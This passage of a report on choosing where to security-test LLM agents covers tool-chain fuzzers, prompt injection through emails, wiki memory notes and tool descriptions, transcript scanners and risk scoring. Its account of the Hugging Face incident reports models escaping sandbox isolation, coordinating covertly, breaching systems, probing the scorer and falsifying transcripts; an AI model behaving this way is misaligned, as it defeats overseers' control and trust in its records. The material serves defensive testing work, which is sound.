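Fixing the 365 vulnerabilities would probably take fewer than 365 repairs. Each one ends in one of the 199 sensitive tools, so many share their last step, and a check inside that tool, which Wu and colleagues recommend, could fix several at once. They report no CVE numbers or confirmations from developers, so the count depends on ChainFuzzer's own oracles. For commands, the oracle only checks whether the attacker's text reached the operation, so it would flag a tool built to run whatever command it receives, even when that tool works as intended.

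### Testing the code behind the tools

MCP servers contain the code that runs when an agent calls a tool, and many agents can share one server. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests this code through an agent, as ChainFuzzer does, but at a much larger scale. It first uses taint analysis to find tool arguments that can reach a command, a network request or a file operation without a proper check. A second analysis identifies the tool where each path starts, because the first may name only a file. A model then writes requests meant to make an agent call that tool with a harmful argument. If the agent picks the wrong tool, VIPER-MCP rewrites the request, and if the argument doesn't get through, it changes the argument.

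VIPER-MCP found that one computer-use agent's file-writing tool puts the file's path into a shell command without checking it. A request to save a file under a specially written name could therefore run a command with full control of the agent's container, though nothing in the tool's description suggested this.

VIPER-MCP scanned 39,884 repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities, 67 of which have CVE numbers. A sample of servers took about 15 minutes each on average. At that rate, the full scan would have taken roughly 10,000 machine-hours, or four days of machine time per vulnerability. ChainFuzzer took 11 minutes per vulnerability, but the comparison is uneven because it tested 20 popular applications with many tools, while VIPER-MCP scanned almost every MCP server found on GitHub.

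The researchers also compared VIPER-MCP with two other scanners on 130 vulnerable servers and 130 safe ones.

| Scanner | What it goes by | Vulnerable servers found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | Traced paths, then tests | 120 of 130 | 0 of 130 |
| MCPSafetyScanner | Tests without reading the code | 47 of 130 | 56 of 130 |
| Cisco's MCP scanner | Tool descriptions and configuration | 35 of 130 | 32 of 130 |

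VIPER-MCP had an advantage, since 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers were in the test only because it had found them earlier. But even if it found all 67 again, it must also have found at least 53 of the other 63. MCPSafetyScanner can have found at most 47 of those 63, and only if it found none of the 67. The advantage therefore exaggerates VIPER-MCP's lead but can't account for all of it.

#### Choosing targets from tool descriptions

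In *ToFu*, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) use tool descriptions, rather than traced paths, to choose what to test. If an argument is described as a path inside the agent's workspace, their fuzzer, ToFu, tests whether the tool will open a file outside it. A model picks about three suitable checks per tool from a fixed set of 74 and writes the first inputs. The fuzzer then calls the tool's code directly for a minute, so the test doesn't depend on getting an agent to make the call.

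This makes the tests fast, but they don't show whether an attacker could get a real agent to send such an argument. The model must also often infer what a tool should refuse, because few tool descriptions include security restrictions. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, examined 1,856 tools and found that only 7% of the main descriptions mentioned them.

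Ananto and colleagues tested 273 servers and got 508 reports. After they rejected 103 as harmless and merged 152 duplicates, 253 real bugs remained in 118 servers. In more than two-thirds of these (173), a tool copied hostile text unchanged into its output or logs, which is usually less serious than letting an attacker run commands. Only three bugs allowed that, and 64 let a tool reach files it shouldn't.

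They also ran VIPER-MCP on the same 273 servers. It traced possible flaws in 48 servers but confirmed only 11 exploits, four of them in tools whose job is to run code. Sun and colleagues, who designed VIPER-MCP, say that such tools shouldn't count as vulnerable, so its automatic judge seems to have broken their rule. On another server, VIPER-MCP traced a real flaw but didn't confirm it because it tested with a harmless web address. ToFu found that flaw by trying many hostile values, so a reviewer shouldn't clear a traced path just because one weak test failed.

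A single run of ToFu can also miss real bugs. Three runs with identical settings each produced between 427 and 436 reports, but only 342 appeared in all three.

### How much comes from choosing the target?

The researchers removed parts of their programs one at a time to see which ones mattered. VIPER-MCP's figures are counts of servers, while the others are counts of vulnerabilities.

| Program | What the researchers removed or replaced | Found with it | Found without it |
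|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFuzz | First requests written for the target, replaced by generic attacks | 34 | 19 |
| ChainFuzzer | The search for chains of tools | 365 | 63 |
| ChainFuzzer | The repair of requests | 365 | 96 |
| ChainFuzzer | Other versions of the attack text | 365 | 132 |
| VIPER-MCP | The step that identifies the tool | 120 | 85 |
| VIPER-MCP | The choice of requests by score | 120 | 77 |

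ChainFuzzer's search for chains appears to matter most, but removing it seems to have limited ChainFuzzer to single tools, since the 63 vulnerabilities it still found exactly match the number that need only one tool. This confirms that testing tools one by one misses most of ChainFuzzer's findings, but it doesn't show that ChainFuzzer picks better chains than chance would. To find out, the researchers would have needed to try randomly chosen chains for the same number of runs, which they didn't do. They also didn't compare ChainFuzzer with any outside program.

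The other two ChainFuzzer results show how much finding vulnerabilities depends on the attack, even with a target chosen. When ChainFuzzer tested the same candidate chains without repairing requests, it found only about a quarter of the vulnerabilities. A reviewer who picks the right path but tries only one request will often wrongly conclude that the path is safe.

VIPER-MCP gives better evidence that a precise target helps. Without the step that identifies the tool, it succeeded on 35 fewer servers, even though it still had the taint alerts and the same testing budget. Again, the loss may be exaggerated, since the full program had originally found 67 of the servers.

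ToFu provides the most direct comparison between selected and unselected tests. When Ananto and colleagues ran all 74 checks on every tool instead of letting a model choose, the number of reports more than doubled. On the tools that only this version flagged, over 90% of the reports were false, but the full set also found 13 real bugs that the selected checks had missed. Testing speed hardly changed, so the selection mainly saved people from reading false reports. Cutting unnecessary tests would save far more time for the support agent, because each run takes about a minute, while ToFu makes about 43 calls a second.

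None of these experiments shows which target a reviewer should test first. AgentFuzz spent up to five minutes on every sensitive operation it found, and ChainFuzzer tried to make every candidate chain run. ChainFuzzer does not rank the chains for a reviewer who has time to test only 20 of the 119 in an average application.

### From open-source tests to a deployed agent

The attacker in most of these tests is the agent's user. AgentFuzz assumes a malicious user throughout, and 225 of ChainFuzzer's 365 vulnerabilities came from text in the user's own request. The other 140 came from outside content, but the agent read it while following a request that ChainFuzzer had written to take it through the chain. An attacker who controls only a web page would have to wait for a user to make a similar request. The results therefore apply more directly to the shop's customer emails than to web pages,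 because anyone who sends an email is a user.

The vulnerabilities are also mostly flaws in how tool code handles an argument. Such flaws are common in MCP servers, where Shi and colleagues found that they made up 43 of 53 known vulnerabilities. But the shop's refund tool could have flawless code and still pay a customer who had talked the model into a wrongful refund. These fuzzers look for operations such as commands, database queries and file access, but not refunds. The shop's reviewer would have to add refunds to the list and write an oracle for them, such as one that compares every payment with the order and the shop's rules.

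One advantage of code flaws for a reviewer is that they depend less on the model. Sun and colleagues tried five models as the agent while GPT-5.4-mini wrote the requests, and VIPER-MCP succeeded on 83 to 88 servers with each. But in Sakib and colleagues' experiment, the same planted text succeeded far more often against some models than others. A test that exposes a flaw in tool code is therefore likely to remain useful after the developer changes the model, while a test that depends on misleading the model may not.

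*AGENTVIGIL*, by Wang, Siu and colleagues, describes a different kind of fuzzer, which searches for text that misleads the model. It looks for indirect prompt injections without access to the agent's internals, and focuses on choosing which earlier attack texts to develop further. An outside tester could use this approach on a closed product, while AgentFuzz, ChainFuzzer and VIPER-MCP all need source code.

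Even with the code, a reviewer needs a working copy of the agent. ToFu ran at least one tool on 417 servers, but on 144 of them no call succeeded, often because the server needed a password or an outside service. The support agent would have the same problem without a test mailbox and a test payment account. The test copy also needs to be isolated from the real mailbox and payment account, since four servers damaged or disrupted the researchers' own machine during the tests, including one that deleted files outside its workspace. It should have the same network rules and permissions as the real agent because, as Wu and colleagues note, these can determine whether a chain works.

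No study gave an experienced security tester the same agents and the same number of runs to see whether they would pick better targets. The closest comparison is between ToFu and Claude Sonnet 5, which reviewed each tool once without running it. The model flagged 119 servers and ToFu 118, with 71 in common. The comparison doesn't show how many of the 48 servers that only the model flagged have real flaws, so we can't tell which of the two chose better.

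## What do logged failures tell reviewers about where to probe?

Once an agent is in use, its logs show which paths real inputs have taken and where the agent went wrong. A reviewer can base a test on a logged failure, which is a real event rather than a possibility in a diagram. But logs are much better for finding paths to test than for ruling them out, because a successful attack often looks like ordinary work.

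### Six kinds of record

The table divides logged failures into six kinds, with an invented example of each from the shop. Most failures have a harmless explanation, so the reviewer has to look at a failure's trace before running tests on it.

| Record | Example | What to test | Possible harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied or malformed tool call | The payment system rejects a refund above the price paid | Whether outside text supplied the amount | The model misread the price |
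| Action outside the task | The agent opens a second customer's record | Whether the email led it there | Two customers have the same name |
| User correction | A customer writes that the agent described someone else's order | Whether text in one record can cause the mix-up | The customer mistyped the order number |
| Monitor alert | A monitor flags an email to an unknown address | Where the agent got the address | The customer has a new address |
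| Earlier red-team finding | A tester once obtained a refund with a false sender | Whether the fix survives new wording and a new model | The shop has since removed the tool |
| Incident report | Another company reports a theft through a tool the shop also uses | Whether the shop has the same path | The shop runs a version without the flaw |

A denied call means that a guard worked, but also that something led the agent to attempt a forbidden action. The same cause might lead it to a harmful action that no guard covers.

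A team with a new agent has logged few failures of its own, so it relies more on other people's incident reports. The Decoder reports that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has collected 44 cases in which agents built by leading AI companies did things their users didn't want, escaped from a test environment or made up results.

Many logged failures have nothing to do with security. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK institute AISI, describes 6,390 attempts by agents built on nine models at 71 cybersecurity tasks. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy detector in 30%. Two agents called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although they had been told to call one every turn. If the support agent ignores a planted instruction because it failed to call any tool, the reviewer hasn't learned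 whether it can resist an attack.

### From a cluster of failures to a test

Suppose the shop's payment system rejects nine refunds in one week because each is larger than what the customer paid. In one trace, the agent reads an email about a €40 kettle, looks up the customer's record, decides on a €400 refund and calls the refund tool. The customer's delivery notes contain a sentence claiming that the price has gone up to €400.

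#### Finding the first wrong step

The rejected call is only where the problem became visible. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates this visible symptom from the decisive step, which may come much earlier. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive step by imagining a correction. Let *Z*(*τ*) be 1 if the run with trace *τ* failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let *τ*<sup>(t)</sup> be the same run with the mistake at step *t* corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. For a single agent, the decisive step is

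$$t^*=\min\{\,t: Z(\tau)=1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)})=0\,\},$$

the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In the kettle trace, it is the decision to refund €400.

A security reviewer has to trace a failure back further than this definition requires. *DeFA* (2026), a method for tracing failures, describes a case where an agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, a second agent compares two rankings wrongly at step 16, and the wrong answer appears at step 19. The method correctly attributes the failure to step 16. Someone looking for attacks would also want to know who can edit the table retrieved at step 12. In the kettle example, the equivalent step is the record lookup, where the customer's sentence entered the agent's context. If the sentence had come from a memory note, the reviewer would need the trace of the earlier conversation in which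 the agent saved it.

Finding the decisive step by hand is slow. Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents, and three experts spent 84 hours labelling them, about 27 minutes per failure. The experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels. Language models were faster but often wrong. Their best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step. On the one hand-built system, the best accuracy for the step was 8.77%.

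Those models are now old, and current ones may score much higher. Still, *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (October 2026) describes model judges as expensive and potentially unreliable on long traces. Finding the original error is hard partly because later steps often repeat an early mistake, so *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) instructs its model to choose the step where a flawed strategy first appeared. A reviewer can use a model's answer as a suggestion about where to start reading.

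#### Replaying and varying the failure

The reviewer next identifies the input and the permission involved. Here the input is the delivery notes, which any customer can fill in, and the permission lets the model issue refunds of any amount through the refund tool.

To replay the failure, the reviewer restores the same email, record, memory, prompt, tools and model version in a test copy of the agent. The reviewer runs it 20 times with the sentence in the delivery notes and 20 times without it. If the agent asks for €400 in 12 of the first 20 runs and in none of the other 20, the sentence is very probably the cause. If the two counts are similar, the cause is elsewhere. A smaller difference is harder to interpret because, as *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) points out, failures in complex tasks often come from several errors that compound. Removing the sentence might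 then reduce the failures without ending them.

Finally, the reviewer varies the wording, the false fact and the place where the text appears, one at a time. The most valuable variation in this case is a sentence claiming that the customer has already returned the kettle. The agent might then refund €40, which is within the payment system's limit, so the payment would go through without a logged failure. The nine rejected refunds would have led the reviewer to a vulnerability that the guard doesn't cover.

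Dehghantanha's survey recommends turning incidents and near-misses into permanent tests. It also recommends keeping a hidden set of variants and changing it regularly, so that developers don't just fix the examples they know.

### Searching thousands of transcripts

An agent that handles 1,000 emails a day produces far more text than a reviewer can read, so reviewers use programs called scanners to search its transcripts. A transcript is a trace that also includes the messages and any recorded reasoning. A scanner can look for specific words or ask a language model a question about each transcript.

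In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure that draws on the practice of UK AISI, CAISI, METR and others. They recommend reading some transcripts before writing any scanner. A random sample is useful, but they also suggest picking transcripts with tool errors, runs that nearly reached a limit, and successes that took suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found a shortcut it shouldn't have used. When a reviewer is interested in a particular moment, reading about five turns on either side can be more useful than reading the whole transcript.

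Their worked example uses Inspect Scout, an open-source program that UK AISI built with Meridian Labs. They had 1,247 transcripts of four models attempting cybersecurity challenges, and the scores were unexpectedly low. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others, because the models worded their refusals in many ways. They then had a language model sort each transcript into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. On a validation set of 400, this scanner reached an F1 of 0.998 for detecting refusals and chose the right category 99.0% of the time.

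A reviewer looking for attacks should expect worse results than one looking for refusals. Refusals are fairly explicit, and one researcher supplied the correct labels for them. A successful injection may be visible only to someone who knows, for example, that the email address in a tool call wasn't the customer's.

Even an accurate scanner would raise many false alarms when looking for rare events. Suppose one transcript in 1,000 contains a real attack, and the scanner catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless transcripts. In 100,000 transcripts, it would flag 99 real attacks and 999 harmless transcripts, so only about 9% of its alerts would be real. To make checking faster, Dubois and colleagues recommend that the scanner cite the transcript lines that support each verdict.

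They also recommend reading a sample of transcripts that the scanner did not flag, which is the only way to find out what it misses. A sample can still miss attacks when they are rare. If a reviewer reads 300 unflagged transcripts and finds no attack, up to 1% of the unflagged transcripts could still contain one, at the 95% confidence level. In a log of 100,000 transcripts, that would be up to about 1,000 attacks.

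#### Grouping failures by cause

Docent, a program from the research lab Transluce, finds and groups failures. A model identifies the main failure in each transcript. The program then sorts these failures into categories and splits the categories until each is specific enough for a developer to act on. In one example from Transluce's documentation, Docent checks whether an agent tried to open files that don't exist, then groups the cases by root cause. Transluce no longer recommends Docent's original search-and-cluster page as the main way to work. Instead, a coding agent writes a plan for the analysis.

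In its sample instructions, Transluce asks for failures that are both common and actionable. That suits a developer improving a product, but an attack that worked only once won't count as common. A security reviewer therefore also has to read the failures that don't fit any group, at least when the tool involved can do serious harm.

According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, Inspect Scout can import traces from ordinary monitoring services as well as from evaluations, so a company could run the same scanner on both. Companies also sell programs that build tests from production logs. In TWIML AI's *How to Find the Agent Failures Your Evals Miss with Scott Clark* (2026), the co-founder of one such company, Distributional, describes turning traces into numerical fingerprints and grouping similar ones. He says this uncovers failures that standard evaluations miss, including what he calls "lazy"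 tool-use hallucinations. His account is plausible, but he is selling the method, and his account doesn't measure how many extra vulnerabilities it finds.

### Metrics that reviewers calculate from traces

Dehghantanha's survey proposes several metrics for comparing agents, or versions of one agent. The Unsafe Action Rate is the share of test scenarios in which the agent breaks a policy. If 𝒮 is the set of scenarios,

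$$\mathrm{UAR}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal{S}}\mathbf{1}\{\text{violation in }s\}.$$

Privilege Escalation Distance counts the links between untrusted inputs and privileged actions. Let *G* be a graph of the agent, in which an arrow from one part to another means that the first can influence the second. If *U* is the set of untrusted inputs and Π the set of privileged actions,

$$\mathrm{PED}=\min_{u\in U,\ \pi\in\Pi}\operatorname{dist}_G(u,\pi).$$

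The table shows these and the survey's other metrics for an invented test of the shop's agent, with 200 scenarios and 1,000 tool calls.

| Metric | Definition | Result for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe Action Rate | Share of scenarios with a policy violation | 12 of 200, or 6% |
| Policy Adherence Rate | Share of actions that comply with policy | 985 of 1,000, or 98.5% |
| Out-of-Role Action Rate | Share of actions that the agent's role doesn't allow | 5 of 1,000, or 0.5% |
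| Privilege Escalation Distance | Fewest links from an untrusted input to a privileged action | Email to model to refund, or 2 |
| Time-to-Contain | Time from the start of an incident until someone or something stops it | 40 minutes in a drill |
| Patch Half-Life | Time until half of the vulnerable installations have a fix | 3 days for the supplier's customers |
| Retrieval Risk Score | Average risk of the retrieved documents, weighted by how much the model relies on each | 0.26 |
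| Cost-Exploit Susceptibility | Expected cost of a given attack over a fixed period | €300 in an hour |

The Policy Adherence Rate looks reassuring because most of the 1,000 calls are harmless lookups. If the agent made twice as many lookups, the rate would rise even though the shop would be no safer. The Unsafe Action Rate doesn't have this problem, but it depends on the scenarios, so a tester who adds 200 easy ones might halve it.

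Averages can also hide a dangerous item. The shop's retrieval score of 0.26 could be the weighted average of a safe document (risk 0.1, weight 0.8) and a hostile one (risk 0.9, weight 0.2).

Reviewers calculate Privilege Escalation Distance from the agent's design, not from its failures, though traces can reveal links missing from the reviewer's graph. Adding human approval for refunds would lengthen the route from email to refund from two links to three. The shop's overall distance would stay at two, because an email can still reach the email tool through the model alone. Every link counts equally, so an approver who accepts everything adds as much distance as a strict spending limit.

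The survey suggests holding back a release if the Unsafe Action Rate rises by more than two percentage points for any type of attack, and gives 100 trials per type as an example. With so few trials, the rule would block many releases that are no less safe than the previous version. If the true rate is 5% both before and after a change, comparing 100 trials from each version would trigger the rule about one time in five. With eight types of attack at that rate, most releases would trigger it at least once. A reviewer using this threshold needs more trials, or should repeat the test before drawing a conclusion.

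### Counts, rates and failures nobody has seen yet

A heavily used tool can log more failures than a rarely used one even if it fails less often. Suppose the shop's logs contain 40 failures in 100,000 searches of customer records and six failures in 500 refunds. The failure rate is 0.04% for searches and 1.2% for refunds, which is 30 times as high. With only six failures logged, the true rate for refunds could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 2.6%, but even 0.4% is well above the rate for searches.

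Ranking by failure rate alone can also mislead when a tool has few logged calls. One failure in 20 calls is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%. A reviewer should run more tests before moving such a tool to the top of the list.

Reviewers should divide the number of failures by the number of calls in which the cause could have been present. If all six refund failures happened among the 100 refunds for which the agent had read delivery notes, the failure rate for those refunds is 6%, and the delivery notes are the obvious place to test.

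Some failures are too rare to have appeared at all. If a failure happens once in 10,000 runs, the number of runs *n* needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once satisfies

$$1-(1-0.0001)^n=0.95,\qquad n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999}\approx 30{,}000.$$

At one minute per run, this testing takes about three weeks. An agent that handles 1,000 emails a day would reach the same number in a month of normal work, which is an advantage of production logs. But if only one in ten of these failures leaves a recognisable record, the shop would need 300,000 emails, or about ten months.

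#### Forecasting from less data

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict rare failures in deployment from a much smaller test. They estimate how likely each input is to cause a failure, instead of recording whether it did. An email that obtains a wrongful refund 1% of the time usually won't work in a single test, but it is riskier than one that never works.

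They then look at how the success probability of the most effective inputs grows as the number of inputs increases. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability that only one input in *n* reaches or exceeds. Their method assumes that for large *n*

$$-\ln Q(n)=c\,n^{-k},$$

where they estimate the constants *c* and *k* from the ten most effective inputs in the test. Under this formula, −ln *Q* shrinks by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold.

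For example, suppose a reviewer tests 1,000 emails. The tenth most effective obtains a wrongful refund 1% of the time, the most effective does so 5% of the time, and those in between fit the curve. The reviewer would then forecast that the most effective of 10,000 similar emails would work about 14% of the time, and the most effective of 100,000 about 28%.

The researchers tested this on Claude models from 2024, mainly with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to make forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the most effective request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

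They also used the forecasts to decide how to spend a red-teaming budget. A tester could buy many attack texts from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one, and had to predict which would produce the most effective attack. The forecasts were right in 63% of 223 settings, while always choosing the more frequent winner would have been right in 54%. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. The improvement is modest, but unlike the fuzzing experiments, this one compares ways of spending a fixed budget.

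Applying the method to the support agent would be hard. Jones and colleagues mostly read the probabilities directly from the model, which takes little compute, and they tested answers to questions, not sequences of tool calls. A reviewer of an agent would instead have to run each email many times, and 1,000 emails with 100 runs each would take about ten weeks at one minute per run.

The forecasts also assume that future inputs resemble those in the test, so the researchers suggest building test sets from past usage. They did not study what happens when inputs change, as they do when an attacker invents a method that doesn't resemble typical entries in past logs.

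### Which failures never reach the log

The most serious gap is that a successful attack may produce no error, because a wrongful refund looks like any other payment. The reviewer has to check a random sample of completed refunds against the orders and the shop's rules to find such cases. Test results have the same gap, since an agent can misbehave and still pass. CAISI reports in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* that it has used transcript review to find and fix cases of cheating in its own evaluations.

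Logged failures also depend on what earlier testers chose to attack. If last year's red team attacked only customer emails, the log of findings will contain only email attacks, and a reviewer who follows it will test emails again. Monitor alerts are similarly biased towards what the monitor's developers thought to look for. The reviewer can correct for some of this by recording how many tests each path received, including those that found nothing, so that a path with no failures in 500 tests can be distinguished from one that was never tested.

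Privacy rules limit what the shop may keep. Dehghantanha's survey recommends logging prompts, the versions of retrieved documents, tool calls, policy decisions and costs, while hiding personal data. For tool arguments and results, it suggests storing a hash, a short code computed from the content. Reviewers can use a hash to confirm that two arguments were the same, but they can't replay a failure from it. If the shop deletes customers' emails after 30 days, it may lose the origin of a harmful memory note that takes effect in the second month. One compromise is to recreate each important failure promptly with an invented customer and keep that version.

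Agents can also falsify their own records. The survey recommends storing logs where the agent can't change them, but this doesn't stop the agent from sending a false account of its action to the log. A reviewer should therefore compare the log with a record that the agent doesn't produce, such as the payment system's list of refunds.

### What log review revealed about the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a case where several of these problems occurred together. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet, with no outside attacker steering them. Also without outside direction, they broke into parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets.

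OpenAI had warnings well before the Hugging Face breach. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal team noticed in late May that models were reaching the open internet from their test environment. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, which OpenAI traced to agents using an improvised message board, but the evaluation continued. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. Reviewers could have used the 27 June alert to design a test of whether supposedly isolated agents can exchange messages.

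METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest published review of the logs. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents had created the board inside a shared store of software packages, using only the permissions they needed to install packages. A reviewer who classified the store by its purpose would have considered it harmless and would not have listed other agents as an entry point.

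Reading the transcripts also changed the explanation for the models' behavior. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the benchmark. A month later, METR concluded that the main motive seemed to be finding out how the automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had been given unintentionally impossible tasks. Reviewers working from the first explanation would focus on protecting the answers. METR's explanation suggests giving agents tasks they can't complete and watching what they try next.

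The records were partly unreliable. In their recorded reasoning, the agents wrongly assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts, and they looked for ways to alter them. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, including tool calls that appeared to run one command but ran another. The data also lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity. There was far too much text for three people to analyze, so they delegated much of the work to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Many messages and transcripts corroborate one another and support the broad account, but the exact counts are less certain.

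OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer on recorded runs from the incident and, as CyberScoop reported, found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Logs like these are useful for testing a monitor because they contain realistic failures. But every run came from a known incident, so the result doesn't show how often the reviewer would interrupt ordinary work.

According to the same report, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall by a factor of more than 100 when they run with the public ChatGPT's software and system prompt. A failure rate from an evaluation with reduced safeguards may therefore be far higher than the rate in a deployed product. The shop's reviewer can still use the scenario. In one test, an ordinary customer asks for a refund on an order that is missing from the records, and there is no planted text. The reviewer checks whether the agent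 reports the problem or searches other customers' records for an order it can refund.

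## How are inputs, tools and failures combined into an order of tests?

Reviewers can combine the three kinds of evidence by estimating how likely a test of each path is to find a vulnerability, how much harm the vulnerability could do, and how many runs the test needs. Published scoring schemes use some of these estimates. Studies of these schemes mostly check whether assessors or formulas agree, which is easier than checking whether testers find real vulnerabilities where the scores are high.

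### A priority score for three paths

The score below is an illustration, not an established method. Let *p* be the chance that a planned set of tests finds a vulnerability on a path, *H* the harm it could do in points, and *C* the cost of the tests in runs. The priority is

$$S=\frac{p\,H}{C},$$

which is the harm a reviewer can expect to uncover per run. The reviewer tests the path with the highest score first.

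Reviewers first estimate *p* from the list of reachable entry points and the code analysis, and can then raise or lower it based on logged failures. The tools' permissions largely determine *H*.

On one of the support agent's paths, a customer's email makes the agent look up another customer's record and email it to the attacker. On a second, a supplier's tool description makes the agent issue a wrongful refund. On a third, an intruder plants text in the internal wiki, the agent saves it as a memory note, and in a later conversation the note makes the agent email a customer's details to the intruder.

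Suppose the shop counts a leak as 100 points of harm and a wrongful refund as 20. The reviewer plans 20 texts for the email path, 10 that give orders and 10 that state false facts, and will run each one 20 times. The tool description needs only five texts. The wiki path needs 10, but each attempt takes two conversations, one to plant the note and one to see its effect.

| Path | Chance of finding a vulnerability | Harm | Runs | Score |
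|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer email → records → outgoing email | 0.20 | 100 | 400 | 0.050 |
| Tool description → refund | 0.10 | 20 | 100 | 0.020 |
| Internal wiki → memory → outgoing email | 0.05 | 100 | 400 | 0.0125 |

With 500 runs, the reviewer would test the first two paths and could expect to find 22 points of harm (0.20 × 100 + 0.10 × 20).

Now suppose the logs show that the mail system has blocked several emails to unknown addresses, all from conversations that followed a wiki read. The reviewer judges that this pattern is eight times likelier if the wiki path is vulnerable than if it isn't. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds of a vulnerability by eight. For simplicity, assume that the tests find any vulnerability that exists, so that *p* is also the chance that the path is vulnerable:

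$$\frac{0.05}{0.95}\times 8\approx 0.42,\qquad p=\frac{0.42}{1+0.42}\approx 0.30.$$

The wiki path's score rises to about 0.074, which puts it first. If the reviewer now uses the 500 runs to test the wiki and the tool description, they can expect to uncover about 32 points of harm.

The factor of eight is the weakest number in this calculation. The reviewer can count how often the mail system blocks emails after wiki reads and after other conversations, but a ratio of eight between those rates is not the factor that Bayes' rule requires. That factor depends on how likely the blocks would be if the path were safe, and they could have a harmless cause, such as an outdated address list in the wiki. The reviewer can also easily count the same evidence twice. Multiplying by eight for each of two blocked emails that came from the same wiki page would raise the chance of a vulnerability to 77%.

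### How easily the order changes

Each row of the table starts from the scores after the log evidence and changes one estimate.

| Change | Email | Tool description | Wiki | Tested first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.074 | Wiki |
| The blocked emails are four times likelier, not eight | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.043 | Email |
| The wiki path's initial chance is 2%, not 5% | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.035 | Email |
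| The email path's chance is 30%, not 20% | 0.075 | 0.020 | 0.074 | Email, barely |
| The wiki tests need 800 runs, not 400 | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.037 | Email |
| A wrongful refund counts 80 points, not 20 | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.074 | Tool description |

Sensible reviewers might disagree about the estimates by enough to put any of the three paths first. The wiki path stays ahead of the email path only if the factor in Bayes' rule is above 4.75, and few reviewers could say confidently whether it is four or eight.

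The score is still useful for separating paths that differ by a factor of ten or more. For paths as close as these, running a small batch of tests on each and then updating the estimates makes more sense than finishing one path before starting the next. Writing the estimates down also lets a colleague see which one they disagree with.

Scoring paths separately also leaves out what they share. The email and wiki paths both end with an outgoing email, so if the shop restricts which addresses the agent can email, attacks on both become less likely to succeed. A successful attack on one path may also raise the chance of success on the other. The reviewer should recalculate the scores after every finding and fix.

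### What published schemes rank

Most published schemes don't rank paths. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications from OWASP (2025), a foundation that publishes security guidance, lists kinds of risk. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) scores individual vulnerabilities. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) scores whole agents. *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) chooses test scenarios for PyRIT, a Microsoft tool. *Agentic Red Teaming* (Fogel, 2026) comes closest to ranking paths, but it describes a procedure, not a formula.

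| Scheme | Reachable inputs | Tools and permissions | Logged failures | Support for its choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Top 10 | In general terms | In general terms | Incidents across the industry | Expert review |
| AIVSS | How an attacker gets access | Breadth of tools, changes of identity | Whether anyone has exploited the flaw | A survey of experts and a study with eight raters |
| AgentRiskBOM | External exposure | Highest tool risk, credentials, approvals | Whether the agent keeps logs | Rough agreement with a second formula |
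| Cloud Security Alliance | Types of interaction | Risk categories | Relevance to real threats | Coverage of known risks |
| Fogel | Connections the tester observes | Permissions the tester verifies | Not part of the procedure | A worked example |

#### OWASP's Top 10

OWASP says that the entries in its Top 10 respond to real incidents, that more than 100 experts contributed, and that the list was peer reviewed. These are good reasons to use it as a checklist. But the support agent's three paths fall under goal hijacking, supply-chain vulnerabilities and memory poisoning, which are all in the Top 10, so the list doesn't help the reviewer choose between them.

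Experts don't agree on the order of the risks either. The AIVSS document lists ten risks in descending order of severity as judged by experts, with goal and instruction manipulation last. The Top 10, which OWASP says is largely based on that list, numbers the corresponding risk first. In a December 2025 survey, AIVSS contributors put it near the top, just behind access control violations.

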